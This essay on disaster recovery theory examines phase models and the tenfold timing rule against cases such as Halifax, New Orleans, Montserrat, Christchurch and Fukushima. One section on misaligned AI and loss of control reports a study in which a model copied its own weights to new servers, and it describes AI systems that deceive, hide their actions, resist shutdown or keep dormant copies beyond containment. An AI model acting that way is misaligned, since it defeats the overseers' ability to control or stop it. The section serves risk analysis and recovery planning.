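# Disaster recovery theory and hazards that do not end

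## What does it mean for a hazard to end?

Disaster recovery means restoring or remaking the services, livelihoods and institutions that a disaster has damaged, as well as rebuilding physical structures such as houses, roads and power lines. Most models of recovery, including the cycle of mitigation, preparedness, response and recovery that emergency managers learn, are based on the assumption that the danger is over when rebuilding starts. That is usually a fair assumption after an earthquake or a hurricane. It fits badly with wars, endemic diseases and contaminated land, and it would fit badly with an artificial intelligence (AI) system that nobody could switch off.

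### The basic terms

The UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016) gives the standard international definitions. A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may kill or injure people, destroy property, disrupt a society or degrade its environment. Exposure means that people and their belongings are within the hazard's reach. Vulnerability means the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make them more likely to suffer from it. A disaster is the serious disruption that results when a hazard meets exposed and vulnerable people. A strong earthquake is a hazard even under an empty desert, but it can cause a disaster under a city of unreinforced brick, where it can kill thousands of people.

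Response is what people do just before, during and just after the impact to save lives and meet basic needs. Recovery follows and includes rehabilitation (restoring basic services) and reconstruction (medium- and long-term rebuilding). The border between response and recovery is blurred, as the UN General Assembly acknowledges, because emergency housing and water supplies often continue far into recovery.

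The same vocabulary distinguishes a hazard from a hazardous event, which is the occurrence of a hazard in a particular place over a particular period. A hazard can "end" without disappearing, in the sense that the harm has stopped and people have reason to expect it to stay stopped long enough to make rebuilding worthwhile. This is what people mean when they call an earthquake "over", even though the fault under the city is still there.

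Official terminology includes little about how hazards end. It has terms for how a disaster begins (sudden-onset or slow-onset), how large it is and how often it recurs. Each hazard is described by its location, intensity or magnitude, frequency and probability, but not by its duration. Speed of onset is a poor guide to duration. The UN General Assembly cites volcanic eruptions as an example of sudden onset and epidemics as an example of slow onset, yet an eruption can last for years and an epidemic can end within a season.

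### What an all clear allows

*Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology*, a glossary from Dominica's disaster office (ODM), defines the "All Clear" as a signal that a dangerous situation has ended, or that the threat has fallen far enough for normal activities to resume. The Caribbean island's national emergency organization normally issues it after a hurricane, tropical storm or tsunami, all hazards that pass without anyone having to remove them.

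When a hazard ends, people can count the damage. Direct losses usually happen during the event or within a few hours of it, according to the UN General Assembly, so surveyors can soon measure them in square metres of housing and kilometres of road, and governments and insurers can budget from the measurements. During a war, new damage soon makes a survey out of date. Deaths from an endemic disease, one constantly present in a population at a more or less predictable level, can be counted each year, but there is no final total. In a contaminated town, some of the harm may be illnesses that doctors will not diagnose for years.

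When a hazard has ended, people can expect repairs to last. Suppose a city has 12,000 damaged homes and its builders repair 500 a month. If the danger has passed, they finish in two years. If shelling damages another 300 homes a month, the backlog shrinks by only 200 a month and the job takes five years. If shelling damages 500 a month, the builders never finish, although they work as hard and spend as much as before. In general, clearing a backlog of D homes takes D/(r − d) months, where r is the number repaired each month and d is the number newly damaged. If d equals or exceeds r, the backlog never clears. The model is crude because it holds both rates constant. If an enemy targeted newly repaired homes, d would rise with r.

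When a hazard ends, the authorities can also lift restrictions. The UN defines evacuation as temporary, and people put up with curfews, rationing and closed borders partly because they expect them to stop. The authorities can meet that expectation after an earthquake. With an endemic disease, a government that kept emergency measures until there were no more cases might never lift them, while one that lifted them too early could see cases rise again.

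It is harder than it looks to tell when a war is over. According to PreventionWeb's *International Armed Conflict (IAC)*, a page on the UN's disaster-reduction website, a war between states legally ends when there is evidence on the ground that military operations have generally closed. A ceasefire or peace agreement is not enough. The same page cites a monitoring project that follows more than 110 armed conflicts, some of which have lasted for over 50 years. If repairs to water mains had to wait for one of those to end, they would be delayed for decades.

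Contamination raises a different difficulty because nothing visible happens when it stops being dangerous. The American Scholar's *A Newer Species of Trouble* follows the sociologist Kai Erikson, who in 1973 visited the coal towns of Logan County, West Virginia. A coal-waste dam had burst there the year before, destroying about 550 homes and killing more than 100 people. Erikson later studied a mercury spill in Canada and an underground petroleum leak in Colorado. A flood drains away and leaves visible wreckage, but petroleum in the soil or mercury in a river stays, and residents depend on instruments and experts to locate it. Caesium-137, a common product of nuclear accidents, loses half its radioactivity in about 30 years, so about a tenth is left after a century, while mercury is a stable element and does not decay.

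There may also be no earlier case to show how long a hazard will last. Mitchell's *Signposts on the road to recovery* classes the mercury poisoning in the Japanese town of Minamata, where people ate fish contaminated by a factory, as a first-of-its-kind surprise.

### Sorting hazards by how they end

Official catalogues sort hazards by where they come from. The UN's disaster-reduction office (UNDRR) and the International Science Council group them into eight types, such as geological, biological, technological and societal, according to their *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025). The final list has 281 entries (UNDRR, *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)*, 2025). It includes war, which the 2016 UN definition of a hazard left out. To qualify for the original list, a hazard had to be able to affect a community, have a measurable extent in space and time, and be something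 people could act on before or after it struck.

Classifying hazards by origin is a sensible way to decide which ministry should be in charge, but it groups together hazards that pose different problems for rebuilding. The 2025 list counts both "tunnel failure" and "advanced persistent threat" (a team of intruders with long-term hidden access to a computer network) as technological hazards. A tunnel collapse is over before rebuilding starts, but the intruders may return by a different route after engineers have restored the network.

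For someone deciding whether to rebuild, it is more useful to sort hazards by whether they stop by themselves, whether they spread or renew themselves, and whether they change in response to what people do about them.

| Class | Stops by itself? | Spreads or renews itself? | Changes in reaction? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ending | Yes | No | No | Earthquake |
| Lingering | No | No | No | Town contaminated with mercury |
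| Self-renewing | No | Yes | No | Measles |
| Evolving | No | Yes | Yes, by evolution | Bacteria that resist antibiotics |
| Planning | No | Yes | Yes, by planning | Enemy army |

Every class except the self-ending one contains persistent hazards, which go on doing harm, or can resume at any time, while people rebuild. Evolving and planning hazards are also adaptive, meaning they change in response to countermeasures.

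The classes are rough. A wildfire spreads but burns out when it runs out of fuel, so for rebuilding it belongs with the earthquake. The answers can also depend on the setting. Measles dies out on a small island once it has infected everyone it can, but persists in a large city because births keep supplying new people to infect. A lone bomber plans without recruiting anyone, so fits no row exactly, though a repair crew would have good reason to treat the bomber like the army.

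Mercury lingers in soil but does not replace itself, so even a slow clean-up makes lasting progress. A few remaining cases of measles can start a new outbreak and undo partial success. But the measles virus has changed so little that vaccines from the 1960s still protect against it, and a method that works this year will work next year. Adaptive hazards offer no such assurance, because they can change in ways that make a method stop working.

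They do it in two different ways. One is evolution, in which copying errors produce variants, a drug or vaccine kills some of them, and the survivors leave more descendants. Evolution has no foresight, so bacteria do not become resistant in anticipation of a new antibiotic. Laboratories can follow the change by taking samples. The 2025 list has an entry for antimicrobial resistance, separate from the infections it makes harder to treat. Evolution also needs reproduction, so every hazard in the table that evolves also renews itself.

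Planning allows a general to adapt without waiting for generations to pass. A general can read about a new defence and prepare for it before anyone has built it, hold fire until a bridge is back in use, or stay quiet so that the other side relaxes.

A quiet period is much weaker evidence that a hazard has ended when the hazard is an opponent that can plan to hide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hazard is equally likely to be present or gone. If it is a disease that health workers would detect nine times out of ten in a month of looking, a month without cases cuts the probability that it is still present from 50% to about 9%. If it is an opponent that hides successfully nine times out of ten, a month without any sign of it cuts the probability only to about 47%.

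### Misaligned AI and loss of control

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of the evidence on AI risks, gives an example of how this can happen by accident. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game where the coin was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a rule that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in place. This is harmless in a game, but a misaligned aim might lead a much more capable system to give false information, conceal its actions or resist shutdown.

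Loss of control, in the same review, means that at least one general-purpose AI system is operating outside anyone's control, and that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the access to do so. Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI agents could not yet work alone for long enough to cause a loss of control. It also noted that the time they could work alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the judgement would soon need updating.

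Other definitions of loss of control are broader. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines it as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as relative, so one group may have it while another has lost it, and holds that people can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence. These definitions include many episodes that a software update would end. The narrower definition is better suited to studying recovery because it includes the difficulty of ending the episode.

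One reason such a system might still be running when rebuilding begins is that software can exist in many places at once, and switching off one machine does not stop a copy on another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers.

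Stopping a system is also different from removing it. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, one of a handful of recent plans for such incidents, Gruetzemacher (2026) calls stopping an AI containment and removing it neutralization. Containment only has to keep the AI from operating freely, so the AI may survive it. Dormant copies could remain on scattered devices and start up again when people relax the restrictions. Gruetzemacher therefore wants the AI neutralized before the restrictions are lifted. That is the right order if it is feasible, but the most severe containment means shutting down networks and even electricity, which food, medicine and life support depend on. People may have to restore some of these services before anyone can show that the last copy is gone.

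Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial incidents, in which an AI works against the response, from accidental ones, such as a runaway competition for resources between automated systems, which stops once someone breaks the links between them. An accident of that kind is closer to an earthquake. Loss of control can also be slower and passive, when people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer oversee them effectively. The system would then still be running because the services people want to restore depend on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* expects loss of control to emerge gradually in most cases, which would leave planners with no clear moment of impact and no clear end.

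In theory, the answers to the three questions would be much the same for an adversarial system that could copy itself and adjust its plans as for the enemy army. Which existing models of recovery would still work if people had to restore power, food supplies and government while the system was still active, or while nobody could tell whether it was? Which models depend on an all clear that nobody could give?

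## What do the phase models of recovery say, and what do they assume?

Phase models divide a disaster into periods, each with its own tasks. The earliest models described what sociologists had seen after particular disasters. In the 1970s, officials began to use similar lists of phases as instructions. The models assume that the hazard has ended. This assumption goes back to the first study, whose author adopted it to keep the subject manageable.

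### From the Halifax explosion to the four phases

On 6 December 1917, a French ship loaded with explosives collided with a Belgian relief ship in the harbour of Halifax, Nova Scotia. The explosion killed about 2,000 people, injured 6,000 and left 10,000 homeless. It led to Prince's *Catastrophe and Social Change* (1920). *The Place of the 1917 Explosion in Halifax Harbor* (Dynes and Quarantelli, 1992) describes Prince's book as the first systematic social-science study of a disaster.

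Prince divides relief into an emergency period, a transition and rehabilitation. At first, relief workers hand out food and clothing in bulk. They then switch to vouchers for local shops and small renewable cash grants, and keep all aid temporary until they have registered every claimant and know how much money is available. Rehabilitation means helping each family regain its former social and economic position. Relief workers in Halifax registered more than 6,000 names, and could not have finished the register if the explosions had continued.

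Prince left wars, famines and financial panics out of the study because they were too large to treat properly, at least "until the ground is cleared". He also left out the effects of living in expectation of disaster, as people do near volcanoes, because studying them seemed likely to lead too far into speculation. He did not claim that recovery from persistent hazards would follow the same stages.

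Halifax did face some continuing danger. Within about an hour of the explosion, word spread that fire was about to reach the powder magazine in the navy yard. People fled to open ground and left their shops unlocked. Telephone service stopped for about two hours while people had to stay out of buildings. The magazine did not explode, but the warning had emptied the streets when thousands of injured people needed help. Halifax was also a wartime naval base still under threat from submarines, and Prince records that people paid little attention to the blackout for many weeks after the explosion.

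Coetzee and Van Niekerk (2012), in *Tracking the evolution of the disaster management cycle*, trace how the idea of phases developed. In 1932 the sociologist Carr described a preliminary period in which the causes of a disaster build up, then dislocation, then a confused delay before emergency plans start to work, and finally readjustment. Carr thought that social change in general ended in a new equilibrium. In 1954 Powell listed eight stages: pre-disaster conditions, warning, threat, impact, inventory, rescue, remedy and recovery. During "inventory", survivors take in what has happened to them. This stage occurs once, after a single impact.

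In 1975 Baird and colleagues, at the University of Bradford's Disaster Research Unit, arranged six phases in a ring. Relief led to rehabilitation, reconstruction, mitigation, preparedness and warning, and then to another disaster. Coetzee and Van Niekerk call this ring the earliest example of a disaster management cycle, but concede that the Bradford researchers may not have meant to produce one. Scholars still disagree about where the cycle came from.

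Coetzee and Van Niekerk also point out that the studies from Prince onwards described how people behaved after disasters, whereas the cycles of the 1970s and later set out what officials should do. This matters for persistent hazards because a researcher studying Halifax could check that the explosion had ended, while a general plan for future disasters assumes that the hazard will end.

The best-known American version has four phases: mitigation, preparedness, response and recovery. The National Governors' Association promoted it in the final report of its Emergency Preparedness Project (1979). Later research on recovery, such as *Transition from response to recovery after the Lancaster, TX, tornado*, cites that report. *Stop going around in circles* (Bosher, Chmutina and Van Niekerk, 2021) collects typical definitions of the four phases. Mitigation limits the harm from a hazard, and preparedness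 builds the knowledge and capacity to cope with it. Response and recovery mean much the same as in the UN terminology, and recovery typically comes after the disaster. On these definitions, people can respond while the harm continues, but rebuilding a power station between air raids does not obviously fit any of the phases.

### The tenfold rule

The four-phase model does not specify how long each phase takes. The best-known attempt to do so is *Reconstruction Following Disaster* (1977), edited by Haas, Kates and Bowden, which the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy (2024) calls the first comprehensive, long-term study of disaster recovery. Its cases included the earthquakes in San Francisco in 1906, Alaska in 1964 and Managua in 1972. It presented recovery as an orderly, predictable process.

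Kates later applied the model to New Orleans, which Hurricane Katrina flooded on 29 August 2005. Kates, Colten and colleagues (2007), in *Reconstruction of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina*, describe its four periods as follows:

- **Emergency:** people search for survivors, feed and shelter the homeless, establish order, clear the main roads and drain floodwater.
- **Restoration:** they repair whatever is repairable among the essentials of urban life.
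- **Replacement reconstruction:** they provide infrastructure, housing and jobs for the pre-disaster population.
- **Commemorative or betterment reconstruction:** they build memorials and try to improve on the old city.

The periods overlap. Restoration starts before the emergency is over, and replacement reconstruction starts well before restoration is complete.

The timing rule is that restoration takes about ten times as long as the emergency, and replacement reconstruction about ten times as long as restoration, or about 100 times as long as the emergency. The evidence comes from what Kates and colleagues call a limited set of long-term case studies, which cover earthquakes in Italy, Nicaragua and the United States, and American floods.

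San Francisco is the standard example. The earthquake and fire destroyed 55% of the city's housing and left 220,000 of its 400,000 people homeless. The emergency lasted 4 weeks and restoration 40, which matches the rule exactly. Replacement reconstruction should then have taken 400 weeks, or 7.7 years. It took 9 years, which is close enough for an approximate rule.

New Orleans is a harder case. Kates and colleagues put the end of the emergency at 6 weeks, when pumps had drained the city. Under the model, that implies 60 weeks of restoration, but they count it as complete after 40, mainly because the levee repairs were nearly finished. At that point, most of the services for which they had data, including electricity, schools, hospitals and food shops, were running at less than half of their pre-Katrina capacity. An analyst who used hospitals instead of levees as the main indicator would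 have found a much longer restoration.

They offer two explanations for the shorter period. One is that the government put exceptional money and leadership into the levees. The other is that a badly managed response prolonged the emergency by two weeks, and it should have lasted four weeks, as in San Francisco. The second explanation makes the numbers fit perfectly, but only by changing the starting figure after the result is known. If analysts may do that, almost no outcome would count against the rule.

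The forecast for reconstruction also depends heavily on when the emergency ended. Kates and colleagues mention another possible date, 3 December 2005, when emergency shelter closed. The emergency would then have lasted 14 weeks.

| Case | Emergency | Restoration by the rule | Restoration observed | Replacement reconstruction by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 4 weeks | 40 weeks | 40 weeks | 7.7 years |
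| New Orleans, until the city was dry | 6 weeks | 60 weeks | 40 weeks | 7.7 years (from 40 weeks) to 11.5 years (from 60) |
| New Orleans, until emergency shelter closed | 14 weeks | 140 weeks | 40 weeks | 27 years (from 140 weeks) |

Both dates are reasonable. Yet the eight weeks between them add 800 weeks, about 15 years, to the forecast for reconstruction.

Kates and colleagues projected that reconstruction would take 8 to 11 years, so New Orleans should have finished between about 2013 and 2017. *The Disaster Cycle*, a California State University, Long Beach lecture page last revised in August 2021, describes the direction of the city's reconstruction as still contested. The 2020 census counted about 384,000 residents, 12% fewer than the 437,000 who lived there just before the storm. If replacement reconstruction means providing for the pre-disaster population, it was behind the projected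 schedule.

It is hard to say how late reconstruction was, because the model has no agreed test for when it is over. New Orleans had been shrinking since 1960, when it had about 627,500 residents, and Kates and colleagues expected its losses to persist because disasters tend to speed up existing trends. Reconstruction may therefore have been complete even though the city had fewer residents than before the disaster. The projection was probably too optimistic, but without an agreed test, that is difficult to prove.

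### An emergency with no end date

The rule has a more basic problem if the emergency continues. If it has already lasted t weeks and nobody knows when it will stop, restoration should take at least 10t weeks and replacement reconstruction at least 100t. Each additional week of emergency adds 10 weeks to the forecast for restoration and 100 weeks, almost two years, to the forecast for reconstruction. By this rule, a city that has been shelled for a year would need at least a century to rebuild. If the shelling never stopped, the rule would give no finite forecast.

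These figures are absurd because of how the rule uses the length of the emergency. Kates and colleagues treat it as an overall measure of how much damage there was and how capable the responders were. That makes sense after a single disaster. If it takes three months to clear the roads and shelter everyone, either the damage was very great or the responders were very weak, and both are reasons to expect slow rebuilding. But in a siege, the emergency lasts as long as the besiegers stay, which could be years even in a city with modest damage and excellent repair crews.

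The end date chosen for New Orleans shows how closely the model's timing is tied to the hazard, because it marks when pumps removed the floodwater that was still doing harm. The date when emergency shelters close depends instead on what people need. Planners could in principle use that date while a hazard was still active, provided that the hazard did not keep making more people homeless.

In terms of the backlog formula from the previous section, D/(r − d), the tenfold rule assumes that d, the rate of new damage, falls to zero or close to it by the end of the emergency. Overlapping periods allow r, the rate of repair, to rise earlier. This is realistic, since telegraph workers in Halifax had reconnected a line within an hour of the explosion. But starting repairs early does not help much if d stays as high as r.

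### Overlapping, unequal and stalled recoveries

Most criticism of the phase models concerns their order. In *Reconsidering the phases of disaster*, Neal (1997) argues that phases overlap, recur and have several dimensions, so researchers should not treat them as discrete periods. A family may be rebuilding its house while its neighbours are still in a shelter, and a temporary camp may become permanent housing without anyone deciding it should.

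Defenders of phases can accept much of this. Birnbaum, Daily and O'Rourke (2015) use "stages" for periods that follow one another and "phases" for periods that may overlap. Haas, Kates and Bowden had already drawn their four periods as overlapping. Kates and colleagues agree that recovery can be uneven, but say the sequence is still useful as a calendar of past experience for judging progress. That is a fair defence of the sequence, but it does little to support the factor of ten. California State University, Long Beach calls the factor a kind of false precision, because reconstruction does take longer than restoration but need not take ten times as long.

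In *Social Dimensions of Disaster Recovery*, Tierney and Oliver-Smith raise a more serious objection, listing the idea that communities pass through uniform phases among the "conceptual dead ends" of earlier research. People of different incomes, races and genders recover at different speeds or fail to recover, so a whole city does not reach a phase on a given date. Officials who assume it does may send the wrong kind of help. Recovery can also stall, as it did in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake, or go backwards. After Katrina, some families moved through several temporary homes into one they thought was permanent, then had to leave that too.

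Kates and colleagues reply that researchers can measure the sequence separately for each group, and the San Francisco evidence supports them. In a sample of residents traced a year after the earthquake, 74% of unskilled workers were no longer in the area, compared with 40% of white-collar workers. According to California State University, Long Beach, the geographer Eugenie Rovai took a similar approach to two Californian towns after the 1992 Humboldt County earthquakes. Rovai sorted news stories by the period of recovery they covered and plotted each town separately. Rio Dell, the poorer town, lagged well behind Ferndale. So the periods can help reveal inequality if researchers don't assume that everyone goes through them together. The reply is weaker against stalled and reversed recoveries, because a sequence of periods doesn't account for a family that keeps having to start again.

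American policy has moved towards the critics. The second edition of the US National Disaster Recovery Framework (2016), which sets out how all levels of government and their partners should organise recovery, still labels its periods short-term, intermediate and long-term. But in a passage quoted in the Center for Disaster Philanthropy's *Disaster Phases*, it states that after a widespread disaster preparedness, response and recovery "are not and cannot be separate and sequential efforts". Officials who followed it would start planning recovery before the response had finished.

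### From the circle to the helix

Bosher and colleagues object that the cycle is a closed loop, so every round of recovery, mitigation and preparedness ends in another disaster, as though nothing people did could prevent it. After Hurricane Katrina, the comedian Jon Stewart made the same point with a chart used by the Federal Emergency Management Agency, joking that the agency had followed it exactly and ended up back in disaster.

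One proposed model is a helix, a line that winds forward in loops. Time runs along the horizontal axis, with no fixed scale, and the height of a loop represents the resources and effort spent. Different colours mark work done after a disaster and work to reduce risk before the next one. The loops get smaller and further apart if risk reduction succeeds, and may stop altogether, but they grow if it fails.

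Bosher and colleagues describe several scenarios for how the helix could work. In the ideal one, planners assess the risks before they build and no disaster happens. In the worst one, poor rebuilding makes the next disaster larger. For example, they suggest that the way Haiti rebuilt after the 2010 earthquake may have worsened the effects of Hurricane Matthew in 2016. In what they call the common scenario, disasters return before people have recovered. Cyclones strike Madagascar and Mozambique season after season and use up the countries' resources, so a later, much weaker storm can cause a disaster.

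This last scenario is the most useful for persistent hazards. It suggests that repeated damaging events can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, because each one reduces the capacity to deal with the next. In the backlog formula, r would fall as the damage continued. Otherwise the helix is mainly a diagram of the problem. Bosher and colleagues illustrate it with hypothetical scenarios and present it as the start of a discussion, and it yields no testable durations.

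### Do the critics drop the assumption that the hazard is over?

Revisions of the phase models mostly drop the fixed order but keep the assumption that the hazard ends. If phases overlap, people can begin to rebuild before the emergency is over, as anyone working beside a persistent hazard would have to do. But overlap concerns only the timing of different kinds of work, and leaves open what to do when new damage undoes that work. Neal comes somewhat closer to addressing this problem by allowing phases to recur, so a town that had started to rebuild could return to emergency response.

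Tierney and Oliver-Smith reject linear recovery, yet they order the causes of good and bad recoveries by time: conditions before the disaster, the impact, and what happens afterwards. They include internal and external conflict among the conditions that affect how well a country recovers, which makes war part of the background to an earthquake or a flood rather than something people are recovering from.

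The helix also assumes separate disasters with intervals between them, during which people reduce risk. If they do this well, the next disaster is smaller. This is plausible for floods, because a river does not respond to the strength of a flood wall, although Kates and colleagues warn that a wall can encourage people to build behind it. An enemy that plans could respond to defences by attacking somewhere unprotected, and the next disaster could be larger as a result. If the damage were continuous, there would be no interval in which to reduce risk.

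The "expand-contract" model, which is older and less famous, depends least on the hazard being over. South Africa's *Green Paper on Disaster Management* (1998), which Bosher and colleagues discuss, proposed that all the activities of disaster management run in parallel, with officials putting more effort into some and less into others as the situation changes. A town under intermittent shelling could treat the wounded, stock its shelters and repair its water mains in the same week, and move crews between these jobs as the shelling rose and fell. The model includes no method for deciding how much to spend on a water main that the next shell might destroy, or for telling a lull from the end of the war.

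## How do people rebuild beside an eruption, aftershocks or contamination?

The expand-contract model proposes running repairs alongside emergency work, but someone still has to decide which repairs are worth making. Officials have had to decide this near a volcano in Montserrat, during a long run of earthquakes in New Zealand, and around wrecked nuclear power stations in Japan and Ukraine. These hazards persisted for months or decades, but they could not evolve or plan. The officials used broadly similar methods. They measured the hazard, divided the land into zones, set conditions for entering or rebuilding in each zone, and moved people out of places they could not protect.

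### Montserrat

The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean, began to erupt in 1995. The eruption destroyed much of the island's infrastructure, and people abandoned about two-thirds of the land, including the capital, Plymouth. The population fell from a high of 10,500 before the eruption to about 4,300. Those who stayed moved north, where the government set up its offices in Brades.

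Scientists at first divided the island into seven zones, which the Montserrat Volcano Observatory (1997) mapped in June 1997 from G (least risk) to A (most). Each zone's status depended on the current alert level. At amber, one of the early alert stages listed in Hooper Museum's *Hazards*, the volcano was building a dome of lava and producing occasional pyroclastic flows (fast avalanches of hot gas and rock). Zone A was then closed, and residents could make only short visits to zone B.

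By September there were only three zones, according to the Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Definition Of Boundary Limits and Volcanic Risk Map* (1997). Only scientists and people on national security business could enter the exclusion zone. The northern zone was suitable for homes and businesses. In the central zone people could live but not run businesses, and they needed hard hats, dust masks and a way to leave quickly at any hour. A phase model has no obvious place for the central zone, because its residents were living at home while staying ready to flee.

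A later scheme, the Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Hazard Level System* (2008), tied access in each zone to five hazard levels, so officials could tighten or relax the rules without redrawing the map. They did both in Zone C, west of the volcano, which opened for daytime entry in December 2011, closed the following March after seismic activity increased, and later reopened, according to Caribbean Journal's *Montserrat's Zone C, Closed Due to Activity at Soufriere Hills, Reopens*. The closure was reasonable because similar activity had preceded fresh magma by up to several months in 2005 and 2008, and it caused little disruption because nobody was sleeping there.

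The rules are stricter in Zone V, which covers the rest of the south, including Plymouth. The Government of Montserrat's *Emergency Powers (Unsafe Areas) Order 2014* (2014) requires visitors to have a permit stating their hours and purpose. They must carry a working mobile phone and a radio, both switched on, and leave at once if the alarm on Garibaldi Hill sounds. Under the order, anyone the authorities moved out on the evening of 8 January 2010 "continues to be evacuated".

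Nobody has declared the Soufriere Hills eruption on Montserrat over for good. In 2024, the Montserrat Volcano Observatory put the hazard at its lowest level but warned that the magma system was still active (*MVO clarifies the status of the Soufriere Hills Volcano*). It expected warning signs before any new eruption. The island's scientific advisers have since raised the possibility of managed access to parts of Zone V, according to ZJB Radio's *Scientific Advisory Committee (SAC) Report Highlights Possibility of Controlled Access*, though the government will decide.

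### Canterbury

On 4 September 2010, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck the Canterbury region of New Zealand, damaging buildings and underground pipes. On 22 February 2011, a smaller, magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck 5 km from the centre of Christchurch and killed 185 people. Damaging aftershocks followed on 13 June and 23 December. Michelle Mitchell (2015), in *Relocation After Disaster*, counts 12,000 aftershocks and more than 100,000 damaged homes. Much of the damage came from liquefaction. Shaking made wet, loose soil behave like a liquid, which tilted buildings and broke pipes, and each large shock could liquefy the same ground again.

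Mitchell, a senior official at the Canterbury Earthquake Recovery Authority, which led the rebuilding, interviewed the agency's staff. One recalled that residents wanted to leave after a big shock, began to think about repairs when the aftershocks paused, and wanted to leave again after the next shock. The staff member had not understood after the September earthquake that the shaking would go on for so long.

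Insurance claims stalled too. A state insurer covered the first NZ$100,000 of damage to a home, and private insurers covered the rest. Mitchell says that widespread land damage made it hard for thousands of owners to move their claims forward under this system. Repeated earthquakes complicate any such arrangement because assessors have to work out which earthquake caused which damage, and a new one can make their figures obsolete. Paying for a new house also makes little sense if the ground may soon liquefy.

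On 23 June 2011, ten days after the June shocks, the government sorted land into four colour-coded zones. Owners could rebuild on green land, with some conditions. Orange and white land needed more investigation. On red land, which at first included 5,176 properties, rebuilding was unlikely in the short to medium term. The ground and infrastructure there were badly damaged, and even mild shaking, flooding or spring tides could damage them further. In the Port Hills, where the danger was falling rock and collapsing cliffs, officials used numerical estimates of the risk to life.

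The government then offered to buy out insured homeowners in the red zone. They could sell their house and land at the 2007 official valuation and transfer their insurance claims to the state, or sell only the land and claim for the house from their private insurer. The Treasury expected to spend a net NZ$485 million to NZ$635 million on the first 5,000 or so properties, according to WeatherWatch's *Govt outlines next steps for people of Canterbury*. By April 2015, about 7,800 owners, over 95% of those eligible, had accepted.

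That rate is less impressive than it looks because some owners felt they had no choice. The Supreme Court later held that the government should have created the red zone through a formal recovery plan, which would have given the public a say. The timing of the zoning is easier to defend. Mitchell (2015) dates the last significant shock to December 2011, only six months later, but nobody could have known in June that significant shocks would end so soon.

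### Fukushima and Chernobyl

After the tsunami of 11 March 2011 disabled cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, the authorities ordered people out of a circle 2 km in radius, then 3, 10 and, within a day, 20 km. They drew circles because they did not yet know where the radioactive material would fall. Later boundaries followed the estimated annual dose in millisieverts (mSv), a measure of the health risk from radiation. Natural background radiation averages 2.4 mSv a year worldwide. Fukushima Prefecture's *Transition of the evacuation zones* (2025) describes the three zones that took effect in April 2012:

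| Zone | Annual dose | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing to lift the order | Reliably below 20 mSv | Visit by day; reopen hospitals, farms and some businesses |
| Habitation restricted | Might exceed 20 mSv | Make temporary visits; repair roads |
| Difficult to return | Above 50 mSv, and at risk of staying above 20 after five years | Remain evacuated |

The Japanese Ministry of the Environment's *Removal of the designation as Areas under Evacuation Orders* gives three conditions for lifting an evacuation order. The annual radiation dose must be certain to fall to 20 mSv or less. Infrastructure and everyday services must be nearly restored, and decontamination must have made enough progress, especially where children spend time. Officials must have consulted local governments and residents. The second condition reverses the usual sequence in phase models, because much of the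 rebuilding has to happen before the evacuation order is lifted.

Decontamination mostly moves the hazard somewhere else. By May 2026, lorries had taken about 14.4 million cubic metres of soil and waste to a storage site beside the Fukushima Daiichi plant, according to Fukushima Prefecture's progress report *ふくしま復興のあゆみ* (2026). By law, the soil and waste must leave the prefecture by March 2045. The source of the contamination also remains. *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* estimates that the reactors hold about 880 tons of melted fuel and debris, of which two trial retrievals had removed less than 4 grams.

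The evacuated area has shrunk by about 80%, but orders still covered parts of seven municipalities in 2026. If the time under evacuation orders counted as one emergency, the tenfold rule would predict at least 150 years of restoration, yet the whole town of Naraha reopened in 2015.

Far fewer people have returned to Fukushima's reopened areas than are allowed to. Asia News Network's *Reopened municipalities in Japan’s Fukushima lure new residents* (2026) reports 17,818 people in the formerly evacuated parts of 11 municipalities, about 20% of the 88,330 who lived there before. Naraha has 55.4% of its former population, Okuma 9.4% and Futaba 2.7%. These figures overstate return because they include newcomers. Without newcomers, the shares are about 3% in Okuma and 1% in Futaba. The prefecture's residence rates are higher, at 72.2% for Naraha and 12.4% for Okuma, probably because it compares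 residents with the people now registered in each town.

Towns that reopened earlier have generally recovered more of their population. Delay may have reduced returns, since evacuees found jobs and schools elsewhere, but the towns that reopened later were also closest to the plant and among the most contaminated. Low radiation makes return possible, but people also need medical care, and Jiji Press' *15 Years On* (2026) reports that many evacuees cite the lack of it as a reason for not returning.

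A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The authorities evacuated 116,000 people that spring and summer and relocated another 220,000 in later years, according to the Chernobyl Forum's *Chernobyl's Legacy* (2005), a review by UN agencies and the three worst-affected countries. The exclusion zone of about 4,200 square kilometres is still closed to normal settlement. In 2026 the Ukrainian news outlet Frontliner counted about 25 "self-settlers" there, people who went home without permission.

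Governments have to choose how much radiation exposure is acceptable, and Ukraine and Japan chose very differently. Ukraine set its zoning criteria in 1991 to keep public exposure below 5 mSv a year and eventually below 1. Japan set its limit at 20, the bottom of the international range for emergencies of 20 to 100 mSv.

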